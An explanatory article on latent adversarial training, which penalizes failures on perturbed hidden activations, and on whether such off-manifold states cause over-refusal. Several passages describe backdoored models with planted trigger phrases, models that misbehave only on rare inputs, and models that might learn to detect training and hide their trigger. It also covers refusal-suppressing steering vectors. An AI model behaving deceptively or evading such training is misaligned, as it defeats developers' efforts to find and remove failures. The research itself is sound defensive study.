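# Off-manifold activations and over-conservatism in activation-space failure penalties

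## What a failure penalty on hidden activations is

An activation-space failure penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss. An optimizer alters the numbers the network computes internally, called activations, until the network misbehaves, and the penalty then increases the loss for this misbehaviour. Developers of large language models use such penalties against failures whose triggers they have not found, such as a jailbreak that nobody has written yet or a secret phrase planted in the training data. The main method of this kind is latent adversarial training (LAT). The altered activations may not resemble any that a real input could produce, and training against them may then remove useful behaviour on real inputs. This problem is known as over-conservatism.

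### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest model Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in this model. The vectors then pass through this model's 32 layers.

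Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stack of layers as a running sum. Each token position carries one vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the update for token t at layer l as

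h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

Here a is the contribution of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and m is that of a small feed-forward network applied to each position separately. The vector h(t, l), at one layer and one position, is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. In models that generate text from left to right, attention doesn't use later positions, so an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

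### Why searching over text is hard

Ordinary adversarial training nests one optimization inside another. The inner one searches for the small change to an input that most increases the model's loss, and the outer one adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the changed input. The inner search is easy for images because pixel values are continuous, so the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each one.

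Text can't be adjusted in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker who appends a suffix to a prompt has to choose whole tokens, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the suffix's length. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^102 candidates. The standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, a training method built on that search, used 6,558 times the compute of plain refusal training. The paper's own latent adversarial training (LAT) runs used 9 times the compute of plain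 refusal training.

Another problem with searching over text is that training can fix only the failures the search finds, and adversarial training has a poor record on failures that differ from the attacks it trained on. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for searching over the model's hidden activations instead.

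### The objective

Cut the model in two at some layer. The first part, f, maps an input x to its activations, and the second part, g, maps activations to an output. The whole model is then g(f(x)). LAT adds a perturbation δ at the cut, and Casper and colleagues state the aim as follows:

minimize over the weights: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ )

For each training example xᵢ with desired output yᵢ, training finds the perturbation δ of size at most ε that makes the loss L largest, and chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δ to x instead of f(x).

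The perturbation bound ε sets how far from the original activation the search may go. Practitioners usually measure this distance in the L2 norm, the straight-line length of a vector. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets ε at 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets it at 2.0. These values alone don't show how much a perturbation affects the model. A perturbation of length 6.0, spread evenly over a vector of 4,096 numbers, changes each by about 0.09, but the same length concentrated in one direction that the model relies on could have a much larger effect. Activations also vary much more along some directions than others, so a bound that allows the same distance in every direction fits them badly. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of the bound is difficult to interpret or to choose on principle. As a precaution,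 they clip every perturbed value to the range of unperturbed values in the same batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant parts of the space.

### One training step

Sheshadri and colleagues give the losses for a version that trains a chat model to resist jailbreaks. Each training example pairs a prompt, such as "How do I build a bomb?", with two completions: a refusal c and a set of instructions r.

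The step begins with a forward pass, which yields the prompt's activations at the chosen layers. In their jailbreak experiments these are layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and each has its own bound ε. The weights stay fixed while an optimizer looks for δ by minimizing

−log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ))

The first term rewards perturbations that make the instructions likely, and the second rewards perturbations that make the refusal unlikely. The optimizer uses projected gradient descent. At each step, it computes the gradient of this expression with respect to δ, moves δ a short way downhill, and scales δ back to length ε if it is longer than ε. The two recent recipes take 16 and 8 such steps. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, eight steps account for roughly two-thirds of the computation in LAT. The search perturbs only the prompt positions.

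Next comes the weight update. The training code keeps δ in place and adjusts the weights to minimize the mirror image of the attack:

−log P(c | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(r | f(x) + δ))

The second term is a failure penalty because it grows as the harmful completion becomes more probable under the perturbation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a similar term but drops any token whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), so making that token even less likely doesn't reduce the loss further.

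The same update includes a loss on benign data, with the perturbation switched off. This loss can be ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers to harmless requests, or it can penalize the model for departing from its original predictions on those requests. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the developers of R2D2 needed such a term to stop the model from refusing every prompt. It is also the only part of this recipe that directly protects the model's usefulness, and it does so only for the benign examples in the dataset and requests that resemble them.

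### Targeted and untargeted, early and late

The targeted attack just described pushes the model toward a particular bad output. In untargeted LAT, the optimizer only pushes the model away from the desired output, as in the objective of Casper and colleagues, where the inner search maximizes the loss on yᵢ. For the bomb prompt, an untargeted search succeeds as soon as the refusal becomes improbable, whether the model explains bomb-making or produces gibberish.

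The untargeted form requires no knowledge of the failure, so it suits a developer who does not know what to expect. The targeted form requires examples of the bad behaviour, but not of the inputs that cause it. It also gives some assurance that the perturbed state is bad in the relevant way, which affects whether penalizing that state has any value. The two forms can be combined, as in the attack loss above, which has one term of each kind. The recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* likewise rewards its search both for suppressing the harmless completion and for promoting the harmful one.

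Methods also differ in where they cut the model. Xhonneux and colleagues cut it at the beginning, so that f is just the embedding table. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings of the prompt's tokens before any layer has processed them, using ten search steps and a bound between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. A perturbation there still has to pass through every layer, as a real token would. A perturbation at layer 16 skips the first half of a 32-layer model's computation and can put the residual stream in a state that those layers would never have produced. Casper and colleagues see this as the appeal of perturbing deeper layers. Representations there are more abstract and compressed, and a small perturbation may trigger a whole behaviour that would otherwise take a very particular text to evoke.

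Some theory exists for the embedding case. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies simplified linear transformers and derives a robustness bound that shrinks as the radius of the training perturbations grows. The analysis is meant to explain why training against embedding vectors that don't correspond to words can help a model resist jailbreaks written in words. Linear transformers are very different from a deployed chat model, so the result makes this transfer plausible but doesn't show how much to expect in practice.

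### What the training is meant to defend against

LAT perturbs activations during training so that the model behaves well on inputs the developer did not foresee. Casper and colleagues explicitly say that it is not a defence against someone who tampers with activations. An outsider can send text but cannot add a vector to layer 16. Anyone who can do that has full access to the model, and editing activations would then amount to a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

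Hidden triggers, also called backdoors or trojans, are the clearest example. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models in which another research group had planted trigger phrases, such as "SpyL4bb". Each model was built to give harmful help only when its phrase was in the prompt. A developer who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it by guessing or by searching over text. But the trigger must act through the model's activations, so if the search for δ can produce the same internal change without the phrase, training can suppress the behaviour while the phrase stays unknown.

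Resistance to perturbations is therefore worth little in itself. The goal is to improve the model's behaviour on text, and the method works only to the extent that resistance to perturbations carries over to that behaviour.

### One prompt and its perturbed neighbours

Take "How do I build a bomb?" again, and suppose that "bomb" is a single token. Its embedding is one of 128,000 rows in Llama 3's embedding table, which has one row per token. The optimizer adds δ to this embedding, and the result is almost certainly not the embedding of any token. *MixAT* (2025), which combines text attacks with embedding perturbations, notes that perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to tokens. If δ is limited to 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size, it can reach another token's embedding only if that embedding is nearly identical to the one for "bomb".

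At layer 16 this is less obvious, because an activation there mixes information from several tokens, but we can still count the possible vectors. The vector at position seven depends on seven tokens, so prompts can produce at most 128,000^7 different vectors there, about 6 × 10^35. These are finitely many points in a continuous space of 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many values of δ lead to vectors that no prompt produces. Longer prompts add more points, but the number stays finite because the context window limits a prompt's length. The perturbation also changes all seven positions together, and a single prompt would have to produce all seven results. At position one, there are only 128,000 possible vectors at any layer, one for each possible first token.

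So a perturbed activation will typically have no matching prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a proof of this for activation steering, a related technique that adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Some perturbations do land on reachable states, which are activations that the model's forward pass produces on some text. For example, if δ is the activations of "How do I build a boat?" minus those of the bomb prompt, then f(x) + δ is exactly what the boat prompt produces. The search can choose this δ if it fits within ε, but nothing in the objective steers it toward such cases.

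However, an activation that matches no prompt exactly may still be very close to one that does. If every number in an activation were shifted by a billionth, the result would very probably match no prompt, but the model would behave almost exactly as before. Such a state is near-reachable, meaning that it lies within a small, stated distance of one that real text produces. An off-manifold activation is far, by some stated measure, from everything that real inputs produce, so showing that an activation is off-manifold requires measuring that distance. The distance doesn't establish whether training on the activation harms the model. The model might learn to behave well in a state that never occurs without losing anything, or it might lose a neighbouring state that it needs for ordinary work.

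Evaluating LAT and related methods therefore requires evidence on whether real inputs can produce the perturbed state or one close to it, whether penalizing failures there harms the model's performance on real inputs, and whether the penalty removes failures that real inputs can trigger.

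## Why penalize states that no input may produce

Most perturbed activations have no matching prompt, so it isn't obvious why a developer should care how a model behaves on them. The usual justification comes from an older problem, which is that some failures have triggers that could occur in practice but that nobody can construct during training.

### Triggers that a developer cannot construct

Good behaviour during training is weak evidence about rare failures. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, shows this with a short calculation. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n training steps and then runs for m steps after release. Suppose also that every step has the same independent chance of going wrong, and that before training any value of this chance was equally plausible. The probability of at least one unacceptable action after release is then

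m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean training steps, this comes to about 1% for 10,000 steps of use and about 50% for a million.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that inputs after release resemble those in training. A model might misbehave only on a kind of input that training never contained. Hubinger takes an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two factors, an adversary who understands the model perfectly still can't trigger the misbehavior without factoring the number. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then read them and misbehave.

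The example works because recognizing the factors is much easier than finding them, and many other conditions have this property. Hubinger also considers a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Here the adversary can't even show that a triggering input exists.

### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano's 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees deals with this by making the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe an input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the model if it would. This method is called relaxed adversarial training. In Hubinger's version, the adversary and the overseer are both strengthened copies of the model,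 because a stronger copy should have all the model's information about possible triggers. Humans are also involved, at least at first.

The scheme relies on a notion of acceptable behaviour that meets two conditions. A developer should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour in every case shouldn't make a hard task much harder. The standard is deliberately low. In Christiano's example, a self-driving car can crash and still have behaved acceptably, as long as it doesn't cover up the crash. A model that does nothing interesting is also acceptable, so a chatbot that refuses every request is marked down only for its average performance, which is measured separately.

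Christiano adds two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on all of them, and if the model would misbehave on any, the adversary must be able to find such a case easily. These conditions conflict, because giving the adversary more freedom also increases the number of cases the model must handle. Christiano therefore allows "an input that contains X" but excludes descriptions such as a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone. That description already includes the misbehaviour, so no model could be trained to pass.

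If the perturbation δ to the activations has no size limit, the search can write the harmful answer directly into the residual stream, and the result is no evidence of how the model responds to text.

### Hubinger's weighting by probability

Hubinger considers it unnatural to enforce a ban on such descriptions and proposes a weight in its place. Let α be a pseudo-input, treated as a condition that an input x either meets or doesn't, and let C(M, x) mean that model M behaves unacceptably on x. He approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

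P(C(M, x)) ≈ max over α of P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

where x is an input drawn from deployment. The penalty has the same form, with the adversary's choice of α and the overseer's estimates of both probabilities:

penalty = P(an input meets α) × P(M misbehaves, given that the input meets α)

The penalty for a description α is the probability that a deployment input both meets α and triggers a failure. If the overseer puts the chance that an input contains the factors of RSA-2048 at one in a million and is certain that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.000001. If no input can meet α, the penalty is zero, however badly the model would behave in the situation described. In principle, the adversary could always choose "any input" for α and get the exact total probability of failure, but a narrower description helps the overseer know where to look for failures.

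A perturbed activation v can also be read as a pseudo-input, "any input that produces v at layer 16". If v is unreachable, no input meets this description, and Hubinger's penalty on it is zero. If v is near-reachable, the looser description "any input that produces an activation within a distance r of v" can have positive probability. Hubinger's weighting therefore treats an off-manifold activation very differently from one that a real prompt almost produces.

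LAT drops this weighting. Its training objective applies the full loss at the worst point the search finds within ε, whether that point is common, rare or impossible. In Hubinger's terms, it sets the first factor to 1 inside the ε-ball and 0 outside.

The practical reason is that the first factor is very hard to estimate. Hubinger notes that the overseer would need a good model of deployment inputs, which could also help a deceptive model decide when to misbehave. He thinks the overseer can be quite uncertain about most pseudo-inputs, as long as training can still bring the estimated total risk down to an acceptable level.

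The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes one way to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding a bad input. The method starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over inputs, approximates the activations at each layer with another Gaussian, and uses the result to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. A developer could search for the input distribution with the highest estimated probability and train the model to lower it. Unlike a ball, a Gaussian can be wide in directions where activations vary a lot and narrow elsewhere. However, the center's methods had not yet beaten baselines based on importance sampling, which samples rare events more often and corrects for the oversampling.

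### Jermyn's limits on edits

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) applies relaxed adversarial training directly to activations. Jermyn calls the network being trained the Agent and the adversary that edits its activations the Surgeon. The two take turns, like the search and the weight update in current LAT.

If the Agent misbehaves when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, some switch inside the network must turn the bad behaviour on. The Surgeon only has to find that switch and flip it, without factoring the number. Jermyn compares this to an intrusive thought. The input is harmless, but the Surgeon forces a harmful idea into the Agent's activations, and training teaches the Agent not to act on it. The mismatch between input and activations is intentional, so the lack of a matching prompt is not in itself an objection to the method. But an unrestricted Surgeon would always win,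 so Jermyn proposes three limits.

Jermyn would bar the Surgeon from editing the last few layers and rely on interpretability tools to check that nothing suspicious happens there. Suppose the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill". The Surgeon can always produce the word by pushing the final layer's activations toward the tokens that spell it. The Agent has no computation left with which to resist, so the edit reveals nothing about its safety. Sheshadri and colleagues later used a less cautious method, perturbing layer 30 in models with 32 layers.

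Edits should also be sparse, changing perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, or about 410 of 4,096. A Surgeon that can rewrite all of them can replace the Agent's state completely, so that the original input no longer affects what follows. This limit makes more sense for individual neurons than for the residual stream, where layers can read and write along any direction, so a feature may be spread over all 4,096 activations.

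The limit on size rules out extreme values. Adding 5 to an activation may be fine, but a huge change to even one activation can break the output in ways unrelated to safety. If the model produces gibberish after such an edit, that isn't evidence of a hidden intention.

A reader commenting on the post suggested replacing the separate cap on each activation with a single budget that the Surgeon could use for a few large edits or many small ones, since small caps might not allow it to flip a strongly guarded switch. The L2 bound in current LAT is one such budget. An L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, would favour concentrated edits. Spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers, an L1 budget of 6.0 would change each by only about 0.0015, compared with about 0.09 for an L2 budget of the same size.

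In reply, Jermyn proposed basing the cap on what the network itself could produce. If inputs and weights are around 1, a layer of N neurons multiplies values by at most about N, and d layers by at most N^d. For 4,096 neurons and 16 layers, this cap allows values up to about 6 × 10^57, so it excludes almost nothing. Jermyn also mentioned a tighter bound based on the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, but it would still limit only the size of an activation, and an activation of ordinary size can combine features that no text produces together. Later researchers have tried to keep perturbations realistic in other ways.

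Jermyn expected experiments on small models to show which limits are right. A Surgeon that always wins would be a warning sign, because the Agent would be making no progress. But this would not reveal over-conservatism, where the Agent learns to resist the Surgeon and becomes less useful on real inputs as a result.

### Covering the reachable states

Let R be the set of reachable states at the layer where we cut the model, and let B be the set of states on which training penalizes failure. If B contains all of R and the model behaves acceptably everywhere in B, then it behaves acceptably on every input it can receive. The developer doesn't need to know which states in B are reachable. This is the formal case for penalizing states that might not correspond to any input, since nobody can list R but it might be possible to choose a B that contains it.

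In LAT, B is the union of balls of radius ε around the activations of the training prompts. These balls don't enclose R. If a trigger phrase moves the activations by 20 and ε is 6.0, the triggered state can easily lie outside every ball. Even inside a ball, the search takes only a few gradient steps and may miss the worst point. LAT can therefore make failures less likely, but the set argument doesn't guarantee that it prevents them.

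The balls also contain states outside R. Because R is finite, almost every point in a ball is outside it, including points near a reachable state. States far from anything reachable matter more, and a larger ε can add them very quickly. Doubling the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^4096, or about 10^1233. If real activations varied along only 100 directions, the part of the ball along those directions would grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Almost all of the added volume is therefore far from R, but this doesn't measure how often the optimizer ends up there, because it doesn't choose points at random.

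If B were restricted to the reachable states R, the original difficulty would return, because the penalty could punish only failures whose inputs someone has found, at least implicitly. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of the same problem from its work on estimating failure rates. Suppose a function is equally likely to be safe on all N inputs or to fail on exactly one, and telling which is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N). A method that considers only activations produced by actual inputs can't give this answer, because its estimate is zero unless it finds the bad input.

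Allowing states that no input produces has the opposite problem. The centre also describes a small network whose first layer passes on the input x and a yes-or-no value h(x), and whose second layer recomputes h(x) and compares the two values. They always agree on real inputs. But a perturbation can flip the passed-on value, and if the network is built to misbehave when the values disagree, LAT will penalize a failure that no input can cause. The centre warns that estimates which allow inconsistent activations can become completely unrelated to how a network works.

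The balls can also cause wrong refusals at states in R. If the activations of "How do I build a boat?" lie within ε of those of the bomb prompt, the training objective penalizes the model for helping when it should help. The resulting refusals come from assigning the wrong desired output to the state. They aren't over-conservatism in the strict sense, because a real input produces that state.

### When extra states are costly

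If a model had unlimited flexibility, penalizing states outside R could make it behave well on all of them without changing its behaviour on R. Real models are less flexible. They have a fixed number of weights, so good behaviour on states that never occur may use capacity that real tasks need. They also apply the same weights to every state, so a change made for one state can alter behaviour on others. And there may be a limit on how sharply their outputs can change between neighbouring states.

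A one-dimensional example shows the effect of this last limit. Reduce the activation to a single number z. A harmful prompt produces z = 0, where the model should refuse, and a harmless prompt produces z = 1, where it should help. No prompt produces anything in between. Let p(z) be the probability that the model helps. Without a penalty, p can rise steadily from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1. Now suppose the penalty demands refusal for every z up to ε. The probability must stay at 0 until z = ε and then reach 1 in the remaining distance, which requires a slope of at least

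1 / (1 − ε)

This is 2 at ε = 0.5 and 10 at ε = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

If p can be as steep as necessary, the model can still always help with the harmless prompt, even though the penalty at ε = 0.9 covers nine-tenths of the line. But suppose the slope can't exceed 2. Then p has a distance of only 0.1 in which to rise, so p(1) is at most 0.2 and the model refuses the harmless prompt at least 80% of the time. The only real harmful state is at z = 0, and a model with this slope limit could have refused there and always helped at z = 1 if the penalty hadn't also covered states that never occur.

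A steep rise can also cause problems when the model reaches p(1) = 1. At a slope of 10, a harmless request that lands at z = 0.95 instead of 1 gets help only half the time, so small changes in wording could matter a lot. Requiring help throughout a ball around the harmless prompt would protect such rewordings, but it would leave a distance of only 1 − 2ε for p to rise. The slope would have to be 5 at ε = 0.4, and at ε = 0.5 the two requirements would contradict each other at the midpoint.

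In this example, ε is a fraction of the distance between the harmful and the harmless activation. A bound of 6.0 in a real model would correspond to an ε of 0.5 if the nearest harmless activation were 12 away, and to 0.9 if it were about 6.7 away, so the bound alone doesn't determine how much harm the penalty does. There is also no simple formula for how steep a trained transformer's outputs can become. The example therefore shows how penalizing unreachable states could cause harm, but we can't use it to predict how much.

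### Removing the mechanism

Defenders of latent adversarial training (LAT) can still argue that unreachable states are worth penalizing, because training changes weights, and the weights that produce bad behaviour in an impossible state may also produce it on a real input. This is the reasoning behind using LAT against hidden triggers. If a trigger phrase works by turning on some feature, training the model to refuse when a perturbation turns on the same feature can weaken the connection between the feature and compliance, which the real phrase also relies on.

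The Alignment Research Center similarly suggests that lowering the probability of catastrophic behaviour on random inputs might also lower it in practice, even if those inputs are highly unrealistic.

A linear model makes the condition for this precise. Let the score for complying with a request be w·h, where h is the activation and w a vector of weights. Penalizing compliance at the perturbed state f(x) + δ, with step size η, changes w to w − η(f(x) + δ). The score at any other activation h then falls by

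η( f(x)·h + δ·h )

Ordinary refusal training on x would also produce the first term, so the perturbation contributes only δ·h. A positive δ·h is what the developer wants when h comes from a prompt with the hidden trigger, but it makes the model less likely to help when h comes from a harmless request that happens to use the same direction. If δ is at right angles to every activation that real prompts produce, the perturbation has no effect on those prompts.

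In this model, training on an unreachable state can repair a real failure through overlap, but the same overlap can also cause the training to damage useful behaviour. The state's distance from real activations doesn't determine either effect. A transformer isn't linear, so the relation won't hold exactly, but the model suggests that a developer should look for directions that are active on triggered prompts and not on harmless ones.

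Training might also satisfy the penalty without removing the mechanism. In the network with the repeated h(x), the second layer can detect whether its activations are consistent with the input. A language model that learned this kind of check could refuse whenever a feature was on without its usual cause, and still comply when the real phrase appeared. Readers of Jermyn's post similarly worried that training might push the Agent to make its switch harder for the Surgeon to find. Jermyn agreed this could happen, but hoped that learning not to act on harmful ideas would be the easier solution. The proposal also depends on training early, before deception is established, when the circuit that detects training and the switch it controls may still be simple enough for the Surgeon to find.

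## Proofs and direct tests of whether a perturbed activation has a matching prompt

A counting argument shows that almost no points in activation space have a matching prompt, but steering and LAT don't pick their points at random. Steering vectors are computed from the model's own activations, and LAT perturbations are found by an optimizer that follows the model's gradients, so either method could in principle be more likely than chance to land on the few points that text produces. Ruling this out takes a proof about how a model turns text into activations. The existing proof for steering builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation.

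### Different prompts give different activations

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Some parts of a transformer are not injective, or only barely. Layer normalization, for example, recentres and rescales each vector, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) come out almost identical. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the whole model is still injective on prompts for almost every setting of its weights.

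Their proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The model's components all have this property if the feed-forward layers use a smooth activation function such as GELU. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in such a set.

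We therefore need to find only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, we can switch off every layer, so that the last activation is that token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, a single attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Since developers initialize weights at random, a new model is injective with probability one ("almost surely").

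Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't move the weights onto the thin set where prompts collide, because a gradient step can't turn a region with volume into one with zero volume. The number of prompts within a context window is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The same researchers also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token activations of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. No pair came closer than 10^−6, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collision.

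### Limited precision

The proof assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, an activation of 4,096 numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more 4,380-token prompts than that, so at least two must share a last-token activation. Strict injectivity therefore fails on real hardware once prompts are long enough, although nobody is likely to come across such a pair.

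In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss extends the theorem to every layer and to Adam, a widely used optimizer, but notes that it doesn't cover low-precision training or clipped weights or gradients. Rounding the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the activations.

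Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between activations in GPT-2 grows with prompt length at first and then levels off. Von Strauss found that separation shrinks as prompts get longer. Both results can be true because von Strauss divides each distance by the number of positions at which the two prompts differ, and that number can grow with length.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

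If every prompt produces different activations, the activations identify the prompt. The SipIt algorithm, from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token, tries candidates for the second position, and continues to the end.

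For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SipIt makes at most T × V trials. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 trials, compared with up to about 10^90 for trying whole prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order.

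SipIt can also tolerate some error in the activations, such as a perturbation. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that two different tokens would produce at a given position after the same earlier tokens. If the observed activation is off by less than Δ/2, the correct token's activation is still the nearest, and SipIt recovers the prompt.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies gradient methods to the same inversion problem, using last-layer activations. Like SipIt, it starts from activations that a real prompt produced. Finding the nearest prompt to an arbitrary vector is a different problem, because there may be no prompt that produces that vector exactly.

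### Why steered activations have no matching prompt

A function is surjective if every point in its target space comes from some input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu ask whether steered activations can also come from prompts. They study three kinds of steering vector.

The simplest case is a steering vector v drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Steering moves the activation of a prompt s from r(s) to r(s) + v, which matches the activation of another prompt s′ only if v = r(s′) − r(s). Prompts are countable, meaning that we could list them one by one, so there are only countably many such differences, and v has probability zero of equaling any of them.

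In practice, people compute steering vectors from the model. The usual recipe is a difference of means, which takes the average activation over prompts with some property, such as harmful requests, and subtracts the average over prompts without it. The result depends on the same weights as the activations it is added to, so it isn't random, and the argument above doesn't apply. This is where the real-analytic property is needed. For a match, the following function of the weights must be zero:

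g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ) − v(θ)‖²

The vector v(θ) is built from averages of real-analytic functions, so g is real-analytic too. As before, one setting of the weights where g is above zero is enough to show that matches have probability zero.

Mishra and colleagues construct such settings case by case. In one case, the two activations come from different positions, i in the steered prompt and k in the candidate. With every layer switched off and all token embeddings set to zero, an activation depends only on its position, and the steering vector depends only on the lengths of the prompts used to compute it. The vector can cancel the difference between the two activations only if every prompt in one set has length k and every prompt in the other has length i. They rule this out by assuming that the lengths vary.

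The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat formatting violates this assumption because it puts the same special tokens around every request. But both sets use the same formatting, so where the proof compares final tokens, the shared tokens cancel in the subtraction and the conclusion still holds.

The third kind is a vector chosen to force a collision at one position, v* = r(s′) − r(s). Adding it to r(s) gives exactly r(s′), the activation s′ produces there. But steering adds the same vector at every position, and the paper proves that at the next position the steered activation almost surely differs from the one s′ produces.

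Activation space has gaps because the input has to be text. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies network components whose inputs can be any vectors, and notes that a chain of surjective components is surjective. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it shows that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective. So an activation at layer 16 that no text produces might still come from some set of embedding vectors, although those vectors would match no tokens and could be very different from token embeddings.

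### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three small chat models. The Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models have about a billion parameters each, and the Qwen 2.5 model has about half a billion. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal, so the model answers harmful requests, and another that gives it an "evil" persona. For each vector, they took ten prompts and tried to recover a matching prompt with SipIt.

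SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. This failure is conclusive for position one, because only single tokens can produce activations there and the search covered the whole vocabulary. However, SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it can't rule out a longer prompt that produces the steered activations at later positions. The theorems cover that case because they allow the activation's position in the matching prompt to differ from its position in the original.

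The researchers then forced a match by choosing the token with the nearest activation at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt, and the exceptions differed at only a few positions. For "Write a program that can hack into a secure network", only a special token at the end was different. Without steering, the model responded normally to these reconstructed prompts and refused the harmful ones. Even a much stronger steering vector didn't move the activations closer to other tokens.

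Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering shifts activations in ways no other prompt can imitate. But simple geometry would produce the same result. Let u be the difference between another token's activation and the original's. After steering by v, the other token is nearer only if

v·u > ‖u‖² / 2

For another token to become the nearest, v must reach more than halfway toward it along the line between the two. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A long steering vector can therefore leave the original token nearest even when the steered activation is far from it. The test shows that the vector doesn't point toward another token's activation, but it doesn't measure how unusual the steered activation is.

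The researchers also tested longer prompts by putting between 1 and 64 in-context examples, each a harmful request with a compliant answer, before the test request. They then measured how close the model's activations came to the steered ones. In the Llama model, the activations were closest with no examples, and the distance grew as examples were added. With 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, so the examples had a similar effect on behaviour to steering, even though they moved the activations further from the steered ones. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

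This doesn't show that the examples work by a completely different mechanism. Suppose the steering vector has length 5, and the examples shift the activation by exactly this vector plus a perpendicular change of length 8, which could come from the additional text. The distance to the steered activation then rises from 5 to 8, even though the examples have reproduced the whole steering effect. A better test would measure how far the examples move the activation along the steering direction alone.

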